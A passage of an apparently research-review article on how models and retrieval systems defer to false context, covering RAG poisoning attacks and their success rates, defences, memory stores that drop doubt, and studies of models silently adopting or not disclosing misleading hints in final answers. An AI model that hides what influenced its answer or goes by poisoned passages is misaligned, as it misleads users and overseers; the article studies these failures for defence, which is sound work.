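| Recursive | 16.1 | 24.4 |

Every row uses the same underlying model, so its parametric knowledge cannot explain the differences. An agentic system that looks for a second source can discover that no other source supports a plain false passage. This helps less against CorruptRAG, perhaps because the poisoned document already describes the other sources as outdated. Under that attack, 63 per cent of the agentic system's wrong answers repeated some of the attack's characteristic wording, compared with 34 per cent of the standard system's. The recursive system did best against CorruptRAG, but Korn can't say how much of this came from better comparison and how much from the far larger number of genuine passages. It was also slow, taking a median of 79.5 seconds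 per question, compared with 6.4 for the standard system and 11.0 for the agentic one.

Looking for a second source doesn't help when there isn't one. Germain's invented hot-dog ranking of technology journalists, which Google and ChatGPT repeated within a day, met both conditions for a successful attack with no technical effort. Hardly any other page covered the subject, so a search was bound to find his, and the models' training had given them no facts to compare with it. The experiments above use questions with well-documented answers, so they probably underestimate how easily someone could mislead a chatbot about an obscure person, a small company or a new product.

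### Defences and the unusual document that is right

Some defences use the model's own knowledge. AstuteRAG, one of five that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested on six of their models, has the model weigh the retrieved passages against what it knows. With GPT-5.2, this cut the average success rate of PIA-direct from 94 to 8 per cent and that of DenialRAG from 69 to 8. GPT-5.2 could evidently reject most of the planted answers but didn't do so by default, much as models in Jeripity Venkata's tests ignored their knowledge until he told them to use it. AstuteRAG helped Mistral-7B less, cutting CorruptRAG's average success rate from 77 to 51 per cent and DenialRAG's only from 90 to 79. These figures don't show how many of the other replies were correct.

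A general warning is less reliable. InstructRAG, which adds sceptical instructions, reduced PIA-direct's success rate on GPT-5.2 from 94 to 18 per cent but had almost no effect on Mistral-7B under DenialRAG. With one planted passage, Dahal and Xiong's own request for caution raised the share of Llama-3-8B's replies endorsing the wrong answer from 35 to 61 per cent on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 per cent on Natural Questions.

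TrustRAG removes passages before the model answers if they are suspiciously similar to each other or conflict with the model's internal knowledge. In Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA test with one planted passage, it looked useless by the number of replies containing the planted answer, which stayed at 60, but the number endorsing that answer fell from 35 to 11. With TrustRAG, the model often mentioned the planted answer in order to question it.

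This filter hurts accuracy most when a model needs its documents. Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG without any attack, using NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that no model could remember. The filter removed 91.5 per cent of the retrieved passages, all of them genuine, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 29.1 to 5.8 per cent. With no documents, the model scored 3.3 per cent. On HotpotQA, where the model already knew many of the answers, the filter removed 12.8 per cent of the passages and accuracy fell from 49.1 to 43.7 per cent. A defence tested only on familiar facts can therefore seem almost harmless, although people use retrieval mainly for facts that the model lacks.

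RobustRAG instead has the model read passages in separate groups and combines the answers by vote, so that one planted document can affect only one group. It reduced DenialRAG's average success rate to 7–26 per cent, depending on the model. Some of the remaining successes may not have been caused by the attacks. On HotpotQA, the success rate against GPT-4o-mini was 31–35 per cent for all five attacks, as we would expect if many of its replies contained the wrong answer even without an attack.

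A vote protects the system only while planted documents are in the minority. Jung and colleagues' ten documents per question usually dominated the search results, and their attack still succeeded on 53 per cent of HotpotQA questions when Llama-3.1-8B used RobustRAG. Voting also works against a correct document that no others support, such as the first report of a resignation among many older pages that name the previous director. Dahal and Xiong found that voting lost correct answers even without such cases. With no defence, Llama-3-8B answered 92 of 200 ordinary Natural Questions correctly, according to their judge model. With a voting method adapted from RobustRAG, 56 of those answers stayed correct and 17 were lost. The judge model gave no definite verdict on the rest, and its verdicts on correctness often differed from those of human markers.

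Separate reading can also leave a system unable to answer. Korn's debate system gave no definite answer to 41.4 per cent of questions even when no poisoned documents were planted, possibly because his version differed from the original design. Attack success rates don't show this problem because they count a refusal as a failed attack, so a system that refused every question would get a perfect score. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) found that none of the papers it reviewed reported the share of refusals.

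Detectors check search results for signs of planted passages, such as one passage that matches the question much better than the rest. Dahal and Xiong set two such detectors to raise a false alarm on about 1 per cent of ordinary questions. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, each detector caught 59 of the 60 replies that contained the planted answer. With five, neither caught any of the 96 such replies, presumably because the planted passages matched the question about equally well, so none stood out.

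### Hearsay stored as fact

An agent also searches its memory before it answers, but software often rewrites what goes into that memory. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract facts from conversations. In every trial, they took a tentative remark that a user called Alice had been promoted and stored it as a confident statement that she had administrator access. A store that kept the original words never did this.

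Losing the doubt affected what agents did. Kwon asked five models to decide on access requests from Alice, whose real clearance was much lower than an administrator's. When the note said flatly that she was an administrator, all five approved 81 per cent of the requests, every one that the false clearance would have allowed. When it said she was "probably" one, the two Claude models approved none and the other three approved between 24 and 40 per cent. Attributing a confident note to an ordinary user or an official record made little difference in most models.

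This can happen without an attacker. In another test, Alice really had been an administrator but had since lost the role. When the same conversation mentioned the change, both products updated the note and the agent approved no improper requests. When the conversation didn't mention it, the agent approved 69 per cent of her requests with mem0 and 75 per cent with LangMem. The test used only four short conversations for each case, so the exact rates are unreliable.

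Competence can't protect an agent here, because a model can't learn from its training what access Alice has. The agent could only judge how far to trust the original remark by the doubt expressed in it, and the memory software deleted that doubt. When told to distrust the memory, the models still lacked this information and referred every decision to someone else, even when the note was correct. When Kwon added a staff directory that listed the right clearance, the three models he tested made every decision correctly, though the directory in his experiment was never wrong.

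## Whether the model notices the conflict and says so

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (November 2026), Luo, Rath and colleagues used an exam question about an 18-year-old with a stab wound to the chest. His neck veins are swollen, his blood pressure is very low and doctors cannot hear his heart, so the correct treatment is to drain the fluid compressing it. The researchers generated a false article that recommends draining the space around the lungs instead, then asked models to use it to update a hospital's trauma protocol.

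A model that copies the false advice into the protocol may not know the right procedure, may know it but not detect that the article contradicts it, or may detect the contradiction and follow the article anyway. The protocol looks the same in all three cases. Asking the question without the article can rule out ignorance, but it doesn't show whether the model detected the contradiction when the article was in the prompt. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in models' internal states and in the text they write around their answers.

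### Memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced the conflict to attention heads in older models such as GPT-2 XL. They used only capitals that the model could name unaided, and put a false sentence such as "The capital of France is Rome" before the question. In the later layers, some heads ("memory heads") retrieve Paris from what the model learned in training, and others ("context heads") copy Rome from the prompt.

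When context heads were removed, the average share of answers drawn from memory rose from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent across eight models. Removing memory heads instead raised the share drawn from the prompt from 50.3 to 88.8 per cent. The models could therefore still produce the right answer with the false sentence in the prompt.

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) concludes that single heads carry both memory and context, so heads do not divide neatly into two kinds. Li, Chen and Tong gave Gemma-2B either one false sentence or a coherent false paragraph. Two of the four heads that acted most strongly as memory heads after the sentence acted as context heads after the paragraph. Removing one of these two raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 after the sentence but lowered it by 0.17 after the paragraph. This evidence covers only four heads in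 one small model, but it shows that a head's role can depend on the prompt.

Interventions on several heads can also cancel each other out. With the false paragraph in the prompt, the right answer had a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the most effective head raised this to 0.12, and intervening on the top three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li, Chen and Tong therefore run the model twice, saving the outputs of a few reliable heads in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second.

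Coherent false paragraphs cut Gemma's average accuracy on six kinds of fact from 78.1 to 0.2 per cent. The two-run method brought it back to 73.4 per cent, whereas an instruction to answer from memory raised it only to 10.5 per cent. Gemma therefore still had most of the answers it had stopped giving. The method can hardly have supplied the book authors and company founders that Gemma then named, because Li, Chen and Tong chose the heads using four examples about capitals.

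The same method can push a model toward the context. On five other datasets, it raised Gemma's agreement with the context from 45.0 to 66.2 per cent. The experimenter has to choose the direction, so the method doesn't help the model identify which source is right.

A model can do all of this without a part that detects contradictions. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied conflicts between facts within a model's own memory and located them in the last few layers of four models. It tentatively suggests that separate circuits retrieve different pieces of knowledge and that the strongest signal determines the answer. If documents compete with memory in the same way, a model could drop a right answer without representing the conflict.

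### Reading the conflict from internal states

Bae and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input, to predict whether an answer came from memory or from the prompt. The probes worked well on the kind of task they were trained on. Probes trained on factual questions and tested on programming mostly had accuracy near 50 per cent, which is chance, though accuracy peaked at 80.65 per cent in the largest of three Llama models. Steering the models' internal states toward either memory or the prompt succeeded up to 12.6 per cent more often than a random baseline.

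Bae and colleagues conclude that large enough models encode the notion of a knowledge conflict. But they compared answers that followed the prompt with answers that resisted it, and both kinds came from prompts with a conflict. A probe could tell the two apart by, for example, the model's confidence, even if the model didn't represent the conflict itself.

Kawada and Kellis studied models that had rejected wrong solutions when checking them but adopted them when solving the problem. In Llama, the researchers could read from the internal state whether the model had judged a proposed answer valid, but pushing the state along the direction that encoded this judgment left its decisions practically unchanged. The same kind of push did change Gemma's decisions. Llama apparently registered that an answer was wrong without this affecting what it did, which is consistent with a model detecting the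 conflict and following the context anyway.

They also found that a proposed answer gains on the correct one mainly because support for the proposed answer rises. That rise is nine times as large as the drop in support for the correct answer. When they changed a model's answer by intervening inside the model, its stated verdict could change to match. A model's later statement that it checked an answer and found it correct is therefore weak evidence that it did check.

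Researchers can misinterpret an edit to a model's internal state even when it changes the output. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) used multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. In one model, a direction in the internal state identified the endorsed option very accurately, and editing the state along that direction changed the model's output probabilities while it explained its answer. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced an effect 61 to 76 per cent as large, so most of the change did not depend on which option the expert had named.

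### Agents that yield to a majority

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for an unstated step on the way to the answer instead of reading the answer itself. To complete "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Ni and Zou call the middle step, here Spain, the bridge. They used only facts for which the model could complete both steps and the whole statement. After the model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, without mentioning any country, city or university that served as a bridge.

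As the model began its second answer, Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens to estimate which words its intermediate layers were preparing it to produce. They measured how often the bridge was among the top 100 words, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity. The table gives this excess, in percentage points, for agents that gave in to the peers. In the "hidden" version, they replaced the agent's first answer with a placeholder.

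| Model | Gave in, first answer visible (%) | Excess for the bridge | Gave in, first answer hidden (%) | Excess for the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 85 | 89 | 43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25 | 24 | 36 | 37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 22 | 73 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 3 | 71 | 25 |

The bridge was still present in all four models when the first answer was hidden. An agent can therefore work out half of the right answer from the question while giving the majority's wrong one. But the signal is faint. When Ni and Zou counted only the top ten words, the excess was 12 points in Qwen3.5-4B and zero in the other three.

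Ni and Zou tested whether the bridge could still affect the answer by strengthening it inside agents that had given in. At the best setting, Qwen3.5-4B returned to its original answer in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent when they strengthened an unrelated bridge. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19 and 9 per cent, and their margins of error touch. Strengthening the bridge did not help in Gemma or Llama. They picked the best setting after seeing the results, so these rates are probably somewhat inflated.

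These results are evidence against ignorance as the explanation, but they don't show that the agents noticed a conflict. A model can represent Spain without comparing Madrid with its peers' answer, and Ni and Zou themselves say that a represented premise is not a belief. A low reading is even weaker evidence. When a coordinator ordered the agents to give a specified wrong answer, the excess fell to 4 points or less in three of the four models, although the agents had just answered correctly.

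### Silent and flagged adoption

An explicit mention of the conflict is a more direct sign that a model has registered it. Luo and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on questions that each of them answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time unaided. The models read a passage supporting a wrong answer, wrote two to four sentences of justification and chose an option. Another model judged whether the justification pointed out a contradiction between the passage's main claim and the tested model's knowledge.

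Only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict, and on most of the question sets the models usually chose the passage's answer. In all five models, responses that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. The most common failure was silent adoption, Luo and colleagues' term for following the passage without flagging the conflict. Flagged adoption, in which a model points out the contradiction but still chooses the passage's answer, was most visible in Gemini and Qwen.

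Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek flagged the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning traces, the working they write before replying, than in the justification meant for the user. So in some of their silent adoptions, the model had written down the conflict but left it out of the justification. Claude, by contrast, flagged the conflict far more often in the justification than in its reasoning.

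The link between flagging a conflict and resisting the wrong context may not be causal. An implausible passage is easier both to flag and to reject, and a model that is about to reject a passage will naturally explain why. Getting a model to mention conflicts more often might therefore not make it better at resisting wrong context.

In a second experiment, the models had to use false documents in writing tasks such as the trauma protocol, and separately rated each document's plausibility. They flagged nearly all the documents they rated least plausible but only about 25 per cent of those they rated most plausible. The top rating means that a document agrees with established knowledge, yet these documents supported answers that every model normally rejected. This is the best evidence here that a model can have the right answer without detecting a conflict, although some documents may have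 contradicted that answer only weakly.

The models flagged the wrong claim about as often in low-stakes tasks, such as personal study notes, as in high-stakes ones, such as hospital guidance. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Claude was more likely to refuse.

### Mentioning the misleading text

Linzmayer and Elhadad used a looser measure on 1,153 medical questions. They counted any mention of the misleading sentence, even if the model didn't object to it. Models mentioned it in 81 to 98 per cent of reasoning traces, but in 7 to 90 per cent of visible responses. The rate for responses depended on the model and on whether the sentence was false clinical evidence or a bare assertion.

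| Model | Responses that mention false evidence (%) | Silent responses that chose its answer (%) | Responses that mention a bare assertion (%) | Silent responses that chose its answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 90 | 9 | 27 | 88 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46 | 15 | 7 | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48 | 2 | 13 | 61 |

The rate of hidden influence is the share of all responses that were silent and chose the wrong option, apart from the few cases where the model would have chosen that option anyway. It is 53 to 67 per cent for bare assertions, but at most 8 per cent for false evidence. A model that relies on a false clinical claim usually repeats it in its argument. A bare assertion contains nothing to repeat, so the model has to argue for the answer in some other way.

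A response that repeats an invented symptom threshold as fact still counts as mentioning it, so the DeepSeek model's 90 per cent mention rate doesn't mean its readers would have learned of a problem.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) found a similar gap between reasoning and final answers in 12 open-weight models. Young added hints, such as a user's suggested answer, to 498 multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. The counts don't establish suppression, because a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whether or not it concerns the hint.

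The rates also depend heavily on the model and on how its replies are classified. When the traces were judged more carefully, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In earlier work that Young cites, three ways of classifying the same replies gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Young also cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

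### When the misleading text takes effect

A trace that never mentions the misleading sentence can still show its influence. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested this on 40 traces in which the small DeepSeek model had reached the wrong option without mentioning the sentence. In half of them the sentence gave false evidence, and in the other half it was a bare assertion. They cut each trace after every fourth sentence and placed the text before the cut under the same question, with the misleading sentence removed. The model then finished the reasoning 30 times from each cut. If it still tended to choose the wrong option, the influence must have come from the reasoning already written.

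In the typical trace, the probability of the wrong answer reached one half about 35 per cent of the way through after false evidence, but only at 72 per cent after a bare assertion. False evidence seems to distort the analysis from early on, while an assertion seems to act closer to the conclusion. A reader might therefore find the fault in the early steps after false evidence, but see mostly sound reasoning with an odd change at the end after an assertion.

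The difference is statistically clear but comes from only 20 traces of each kind from one model. Linzmayer and Elhadad also chose questions on which the misleading sentence had a sizeable effect. They did not compare these traces with ones written without misleading text, so some of the late rise after an assertion may occur only because models normally settle on an answer late.

### Asking the model why

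Asking a model to explain its answer afterwards reveals little about the influence of the context. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, the expert's endorsement raised the rate at which three small models chose the wrong option by 64 to 68 points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent. The question ended in "Because", which may have encouraged a reason drawn from the subject matter, but the expert was still the main cause of many of these answers.

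A model can also give a plausible explanation whether it follows a false document or resists it. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata compared 71 pairs of replies in which the same model followed a false document under one instruction and resisted it under another. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to a false claim that the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki was a politician. Both times it recalled that he was an astronomer who had co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar, but it partly accepted the claim in one reply and rejected it in the other.

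The reasoning in replies that reached opposite decisions had an average similarity of 0.784, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.817 for replies that reached the same decision and 0.140 for unrelated questions. This measure mostly captures subject matter, so replies about the same person would score highly anyway. Even so, a reader could not have predicted Claude's decision from the facts it listed about Seki.

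The models' own confidence ratings, from 1 to 5, were slightly more informative. On obscure subjects, the models rated their confidence higher when they had known the answer unaided, but the correlation was only 0.134, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation.

### Uncertainty scores

A system could instead check how uncertain a model was as it wrote, without relying on what it reports. If a model registers a conflict, its uncertainty might rise. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, tested this on three models with 9, 12 and 7 billion parameters. They computed an uncertainty score for each word piece from a₁ to a_K, the raw scores of the K likeliest candidates:

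uncertainty = K / ((a₁ + 1) + (a₂ + 1) + … + (a_K + 1))

High raw scores therefore give low uncertainty. Zhou, Medina and Chawla sampled 15 answers to each question with no context and 15 with a misleading passage, then selected questions on which a model went from mostly right to mostly wrong. Uncertainty on these questions generally became lower or more narrowly concentrated rather than rising, most of all in Gemma3-12B. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given a passage saying that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 American election. It named him as president, with higher raw scores than it had given its answer without the passage.

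The models' confidence in these wrong answers is less surprising given that the prompt told them to answer strictly from the sources provided. The confidence score measures how certain a model is about the next word, and a clear passage makes the next word easy to predict even when the passage is false. A high score therefore doesn't mean the model has good reason to believe the passage. A system that sends only uncertain answers to a human reviewer would miss many of these errors.

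Zhou, Medina and Chawla found that probes that read a model's internal states were generally better than uncertainty scores at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the best probe for Qwen reached 0.794 and the best uncertainty score reached 0.642, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They ran this comparison without added context, so it doesn't show whether probes would catch errors caused by a misleading passage.

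### What a reader of the final answer can tell

When a model flags a conflict, the warning is worth taking seriously, but readers can infer very little from the absence of one. The context may have been right, or the model may have missed a plausible error or noted it only in reasoning that the reader can't see. A confident tone and a coherent argument aren't much help either, because models produce both for wrong answers taken from the context.

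Another model reading the same response has much the same difficulty. Linzmayer and Elhadad asked a monitor model to identify answers that misleading text had corrupted. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it caught 78 per cent of them when given an open model's full reasoning trace and guidance on what to look for, but never more than 32 per cent from the visible response. Developers of frontier models usually withhold the full trace.

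A reader who controls the prompt can compare the response with the answer the model gives without the context, but a difference doesn't show which answer is right.

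## What makes deference more selective

A useful remedy for deference to wrong context has to raise resistance (the share of its right answers a model keeps when the context is wrong) without lowering receptivity (the share of its wrong answers it corrects when the context is right). Adding the two gives a rough test. Suppose a model switches to the answer in the context 40 per cent of the time, whether or not that answer is right. It keeps 60 per cent of its right answers and corrects 40 per cent of its wrong ones, so the sum is 100. The sum is also 100 for a model that switches more or less often, as long as it switches equally often to right and wrong answers. It exceeds 100 only if the model accepts right claims more often than wrong ones, either because it judges the claims well or because it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

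### Telling a model to stand firm

Hussain and Nielbo tried to make the 23 models in their peer study more selective about when they defer by changing the prompt. Under the first five changes below, the models still had to answer immediately. The figures are percentages on MMLU.

| Change to the prompt | Resistance | Receptivity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 59.6 | 134.5 |
| One peer dissents with a different wrong answer | 76.4 | 55.9 | 132.3 |
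| "Focus only on the question itself" | 80.0 | 53.8 | 133.8 |
| The model is a confident, independent expert | 79.4 | 50.1 | 129.5 |
| Switch only for a specific reason | 79.8 | 48.9 | 128.7 |
| Reconsider the question on its merits (Reflection) | 82.8 | 44.3 | 127.1 |
| Reason step by step before answering | 77.5 | 61.8 | 139.3 |

All five quick-answer methods increased resistance somewhat and reduced receptivity. When Hussain and Nielbo plotted one against the other, these methods and the unchanged prompt lay close to a single downward-sloping line on each of their three tests (R² between 0.80 and 0.90, where 1 is a perfect fit). The line also sloped downward for 22 of the 23 models individually on MMLU and for all 23 on the other two tests, so the pattern isn't a product of averaging.

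Reflection raised the model's resistance to wrong peers by 7.9 points but lowered its receptivity to correct ones by 15.3. It therefore improves accuracy only if cases where the model is right and its peers are wrong are at least about twice as common as the reverse.

Hussain and Nielbo wrote the "specific reason" prompt to make models more selective, but it raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7. They explain that a confident wrong peer and a confident right one look identical in the prompt, so an instruction to be wary applies to both. They tested only one wording of each method, and a better wording might help somewhat more.

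Prompts against sycophancy have the same problem. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) includes tests in which models are told the right answer to questions they first got wrong. Sycophancy and useful updating correlated at 0.90 across open-weight models and several remedies, so models that yielded less to wrong claims generally learned less from right ones.

### Reasoning before answering

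In the last row of the table, models had up to 2,048 tokens to work through the question before answering. Neither gain is clearly different from zero across all of MMLU, but that average combines two kinds of subject.

| MMLU subjects | Resistance, quick answer | Resistance, reasoning | Receptivity, quick answer | Receptivity, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivable | 70.7 | 77.9 | 62.9 | 72.5 |
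| Recall | 76.3 | 77.1 | 57.9 | 56.7 |

Reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on subjects where answers can be derived, but had little effect on subjects that rely on recall. A model that can complete a derivation has evidence that does not come from its peers. Many GPQA questions have derivable answers, but these models seldom solved them, and reasoning on GPQA raised resistance by 4.7 points while lowering receptivity by 10.0.

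Hussain and Nielbo sorted the subjects after seeing the pattern across the three tests, which could have biased the sorting. However, a rater who knew only the sorting rule agreed with them on 56 of the 57 subjects, and the effect appeared in both halves when they divided each list in two.

A bigger concern is that the study sorted answers into right and wrong using the models' quick replies, and never tested the models reasoning without peers. When a question can be worked out, reasoning alone would correct some hasty mistakes, even without a peer suggesting the right answer. So part of the gain in receptivity may just be a gain in accuracy. That distinction doesn't matter to an operator who wants right answers, but it weakens the evidence that reasoning helps models judge what others tell them.

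Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) found in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* that reasoning made models less receptive to peers' answers. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 questions about logic, science and common misconceptions. Each model answered, read the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. The table shows the results when the peers were unanimous.

| Prompt | Resistance | Receptivity | Sum |
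|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 36.1 | 52.7 | 88.8 |
| Think step by step in both rounds | 63.5 | 32.5 | 96.0 |
| Reflect on the conversation, then revise | 58.8 | 33.4 | 92.2 |

Step-by-step reasoning increased the models' resistance more than it reduced their receptivity, but the two scores still summed to less than 100, so on average the models abandoned right answers at a higher rate than they corrected wrong ones. Individual models varied widely. When they answered immediately and no peer had a title, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5 per cent of its right answers and corrected 98.2 per cent of its wrong ones, so it copied its peers almost every time. Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4 per cent and corrected only 5.0 per cent.

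These models deferred even on questions they could answer. When the peers agreed on a wrong answer, 62.9 per cent of the models' correct first answers became wrong, and 56.8 per cent of their wrong first answers changed to the peers' answer. The 56.8 per cent figure is probably a little low, because some of the wrong first answers must have matched the peers' answer already.

Differences in method may explain why reasoning helped in one study and not clearly in the other. Qu and colleagues had the models reason before their first answer as well, so the wrong first answers were ones that reasoning had already failed to prevent. Hussain and Nielbo's models were reasoning about the questions for the first time. The first round of reasoning in Qu and colleagues' experiment also stayed in the conversation. When all the peers were right, models kept 27.4 per cent of their wrong answers without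 step-by-step reasoning and 50.3 per cent with it. Ni's replay experiment likewise found that earlier working makes models more likely to keep their answers, whether right or wrong. Qu and colleagues' models were also smaller, and the prompt asked them only to explain their reasoning briefly.

A system can avoid some deference to wrong answers by having the model work out its own answer before it sees anyone else's, but this only helps on problems the model can usually solve. On other problems, the model enters the discussion with an argument for a wrong answer.

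Reasoning may also tie deference more closely to competence. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), step-by-step reasoning cut the rate at which twelve models followed a unanimous majority from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent. Without reasoning, models that could solve a larger share of the problems tended to conform less, but the correlation was −0.45, which could be chance with only twelve models. With reasoning it was −0.66, which is less likely to be chance. These figures measure only how well models resist the majority.

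On disputed questions, reasoning may give a model little basis for choosing an answer. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) collected 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with documents on both sides. Step-by-step reasoning changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. Individual answers may still have changed, because shifts toward "yes" and shifts toward "no" would cancel out in the average.

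### Comparing the two answers

A system can also query the model twice, once with the document and once without, and keep the answer with the higher average token probability. Wu and colleagues tried this on ClashEval, and it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 69.3 per cent.

Comparing raw probabilities favours the document, because a model usually gives a very high probability to an answer it copies from the page. Wu and colleagues therefore compared percentiles. For example, an unaided answer with a probability of 0.80 might rank above most other unaided answers, while an answer with a probability of 0.95 might rank low among those given with a document. The system would then keep the unaided answer.

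The table shows the effect of the percentile method. All figures are percentages. The error rates are double Wu and colleagues' summary figures, for the reason given earlier.

| Model | Document's wrong answer taken, before | After | Own wrong answer kept, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 21.4 | 4.2 | 17.0 | 61.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 22.0 | 5.6 | 29.4 | 53.9 | 70.1 |
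| Llama-3 | 52.8 | 22.2 | 4.2 | 37.6 | 50.0 | 64.9 |

All three models became much more resistant and somewhat less receptive. A general shift toward memory doesn't fully explain the change. When Wu and colleagues randomly replaced GPT-4o's answers with its unaided ones until it kept as many of its own wrong answers as it had after the change, accuracy was only 57.5 per cent. Token probabilities therefore contain information about which answer is right, and the models don't use it well by default.

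Accuracy here gives equal weight to cases where only the model is right and cases where only the document is right. In a good document collection, the document should be the one that is right far more often. By a rough calculation from the table, the method stops helping GPT-4o when those cases outnumber the cases where only the model is right by more than about three to one. The method also needs token probabilities, which some providers withhold.

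Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, make the comparison in words, which works with any model. Suppose a user asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the search returns a page claiming that it does. Their method, Context-Driven Decomposition, takes the model through five steps:

1. State the answer that the page implies (yes).
2. State the answer from memory (no).
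3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, find the claim on the page that causes the conflict and check it against established history or science.
5. Settle the conflict and answer.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 2,250 questions, each with a genuine passage and an altered one. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy with the altered passages from 63.0 to 78.1 per cent. Most of the improvement came on swapped names and direct contradictions, where there is one false claim to find. A simpler prompt instructing the model to use the passage unless it conflicted with established facts raised accuracy to 73.5 per cent, about two-thirds of the gain.

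With the genuine passages, accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.2 per cent. Given these figures, the method raises overall accuracy only if more than about 54 per cent of passages are wrong, which should be rare outside a deliberate attack.

The steps affect the result. Accuracy on altered passages was 65.1 per cent without the fourth step and 66.0 per cent without the third. It was 40.1 per cent with five empty steps of similar length, such as restating the question, although badly formatted replies may explain some of that drop. The method does more than restore what the model remembers. Gemini answered only 44.7 per cent of the questions correctly without a passage, so it must often have found the right answer in the unaltered parts of the text. The model also states its "memory" in step two with the false passage already in its context, so the passage may have influenced what it states.

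Chen and colleagues then tried to use the method only where it was needed. With a separate prompt, they scored how strongly each passage contradicted the model's own answer, and they applied the five steps only to passages with high scores. Accuracy was 68.5 per cent with 30 per cent of the altered passages checked, compared with about 67.5 per cent if the same share had been chosen at random. This version was therefore hardly better than chance at picking the passages that needed checking, though they tested only one threshold and a better one may exist.

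### Questioning the premise in mathematics

Petrov and colleagues tried several ways to stop models from offering proofs of the false theorems in BrokenMath. The simplest, telling the model to check that a statement is correct before trying to prove it, cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs from 70.1 to about 36 per cent. That moved it from the worst of the eleven models to among the best. DeepSeek could evidently detect many of the false statements but did not check them unless told to.

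They tried more remedies on the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

| Remedy | False statements "proved" (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 50.9 |
| Instruction to check the statement first | 43.7 |
| Repeated self-verification | 43.1 |
| Self-verification with a warning about false premises | 32.1 |

In repeated self-verification, the model writes a solution, looks for faults in it and revises it several times. The last version also warns both the solver and the verifier that the model tends to accept false premises. Combining self-verification with the warning worked better than either alone, which suggests that each prevents some errors that the other does not.

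Choosing among several replies was less effective. When Qwen3-4B wrote four replies and judged them in a knockout tournament, its rate of false proofs fell by only 5.3 points. At least one of the four often rejected the false statement, but the model picked a false proof instead. Choosing among 16 replies by the model's stated confidence also helped little. The best version, which took the *least* confident reply, lowered Qwen3-235B's rate by 6.4 points.

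These results cover only false statements. A prompt that makes a model suspicious of every theorem could also make it reject true ones, so an operator would need to test the prompt on both true and false theorems.

### Training models to choose

To fine-tune Qwen3-4B, Petrov and colleagues made false versions of about half of roughly 15,000 problems and collected the model's replies. They kept replies that disproved a false statement and recovered the original theorem, along with attempts to solve the unaltered problems. Training on a selection of these lowered the rate of false proofs by 4.6 percentage points. With 501 test problems, each rate has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so this small improvement could be partly chance. The model did not become more suspicious in general, since the share of original problems it solved rose from 33.6 to 37.9 per cent.

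One possible reason for the weak result is that Qwen3-4B learned from its own successes. It learned how to respond to false statements it could already detect, but got little help with those it couldn't.

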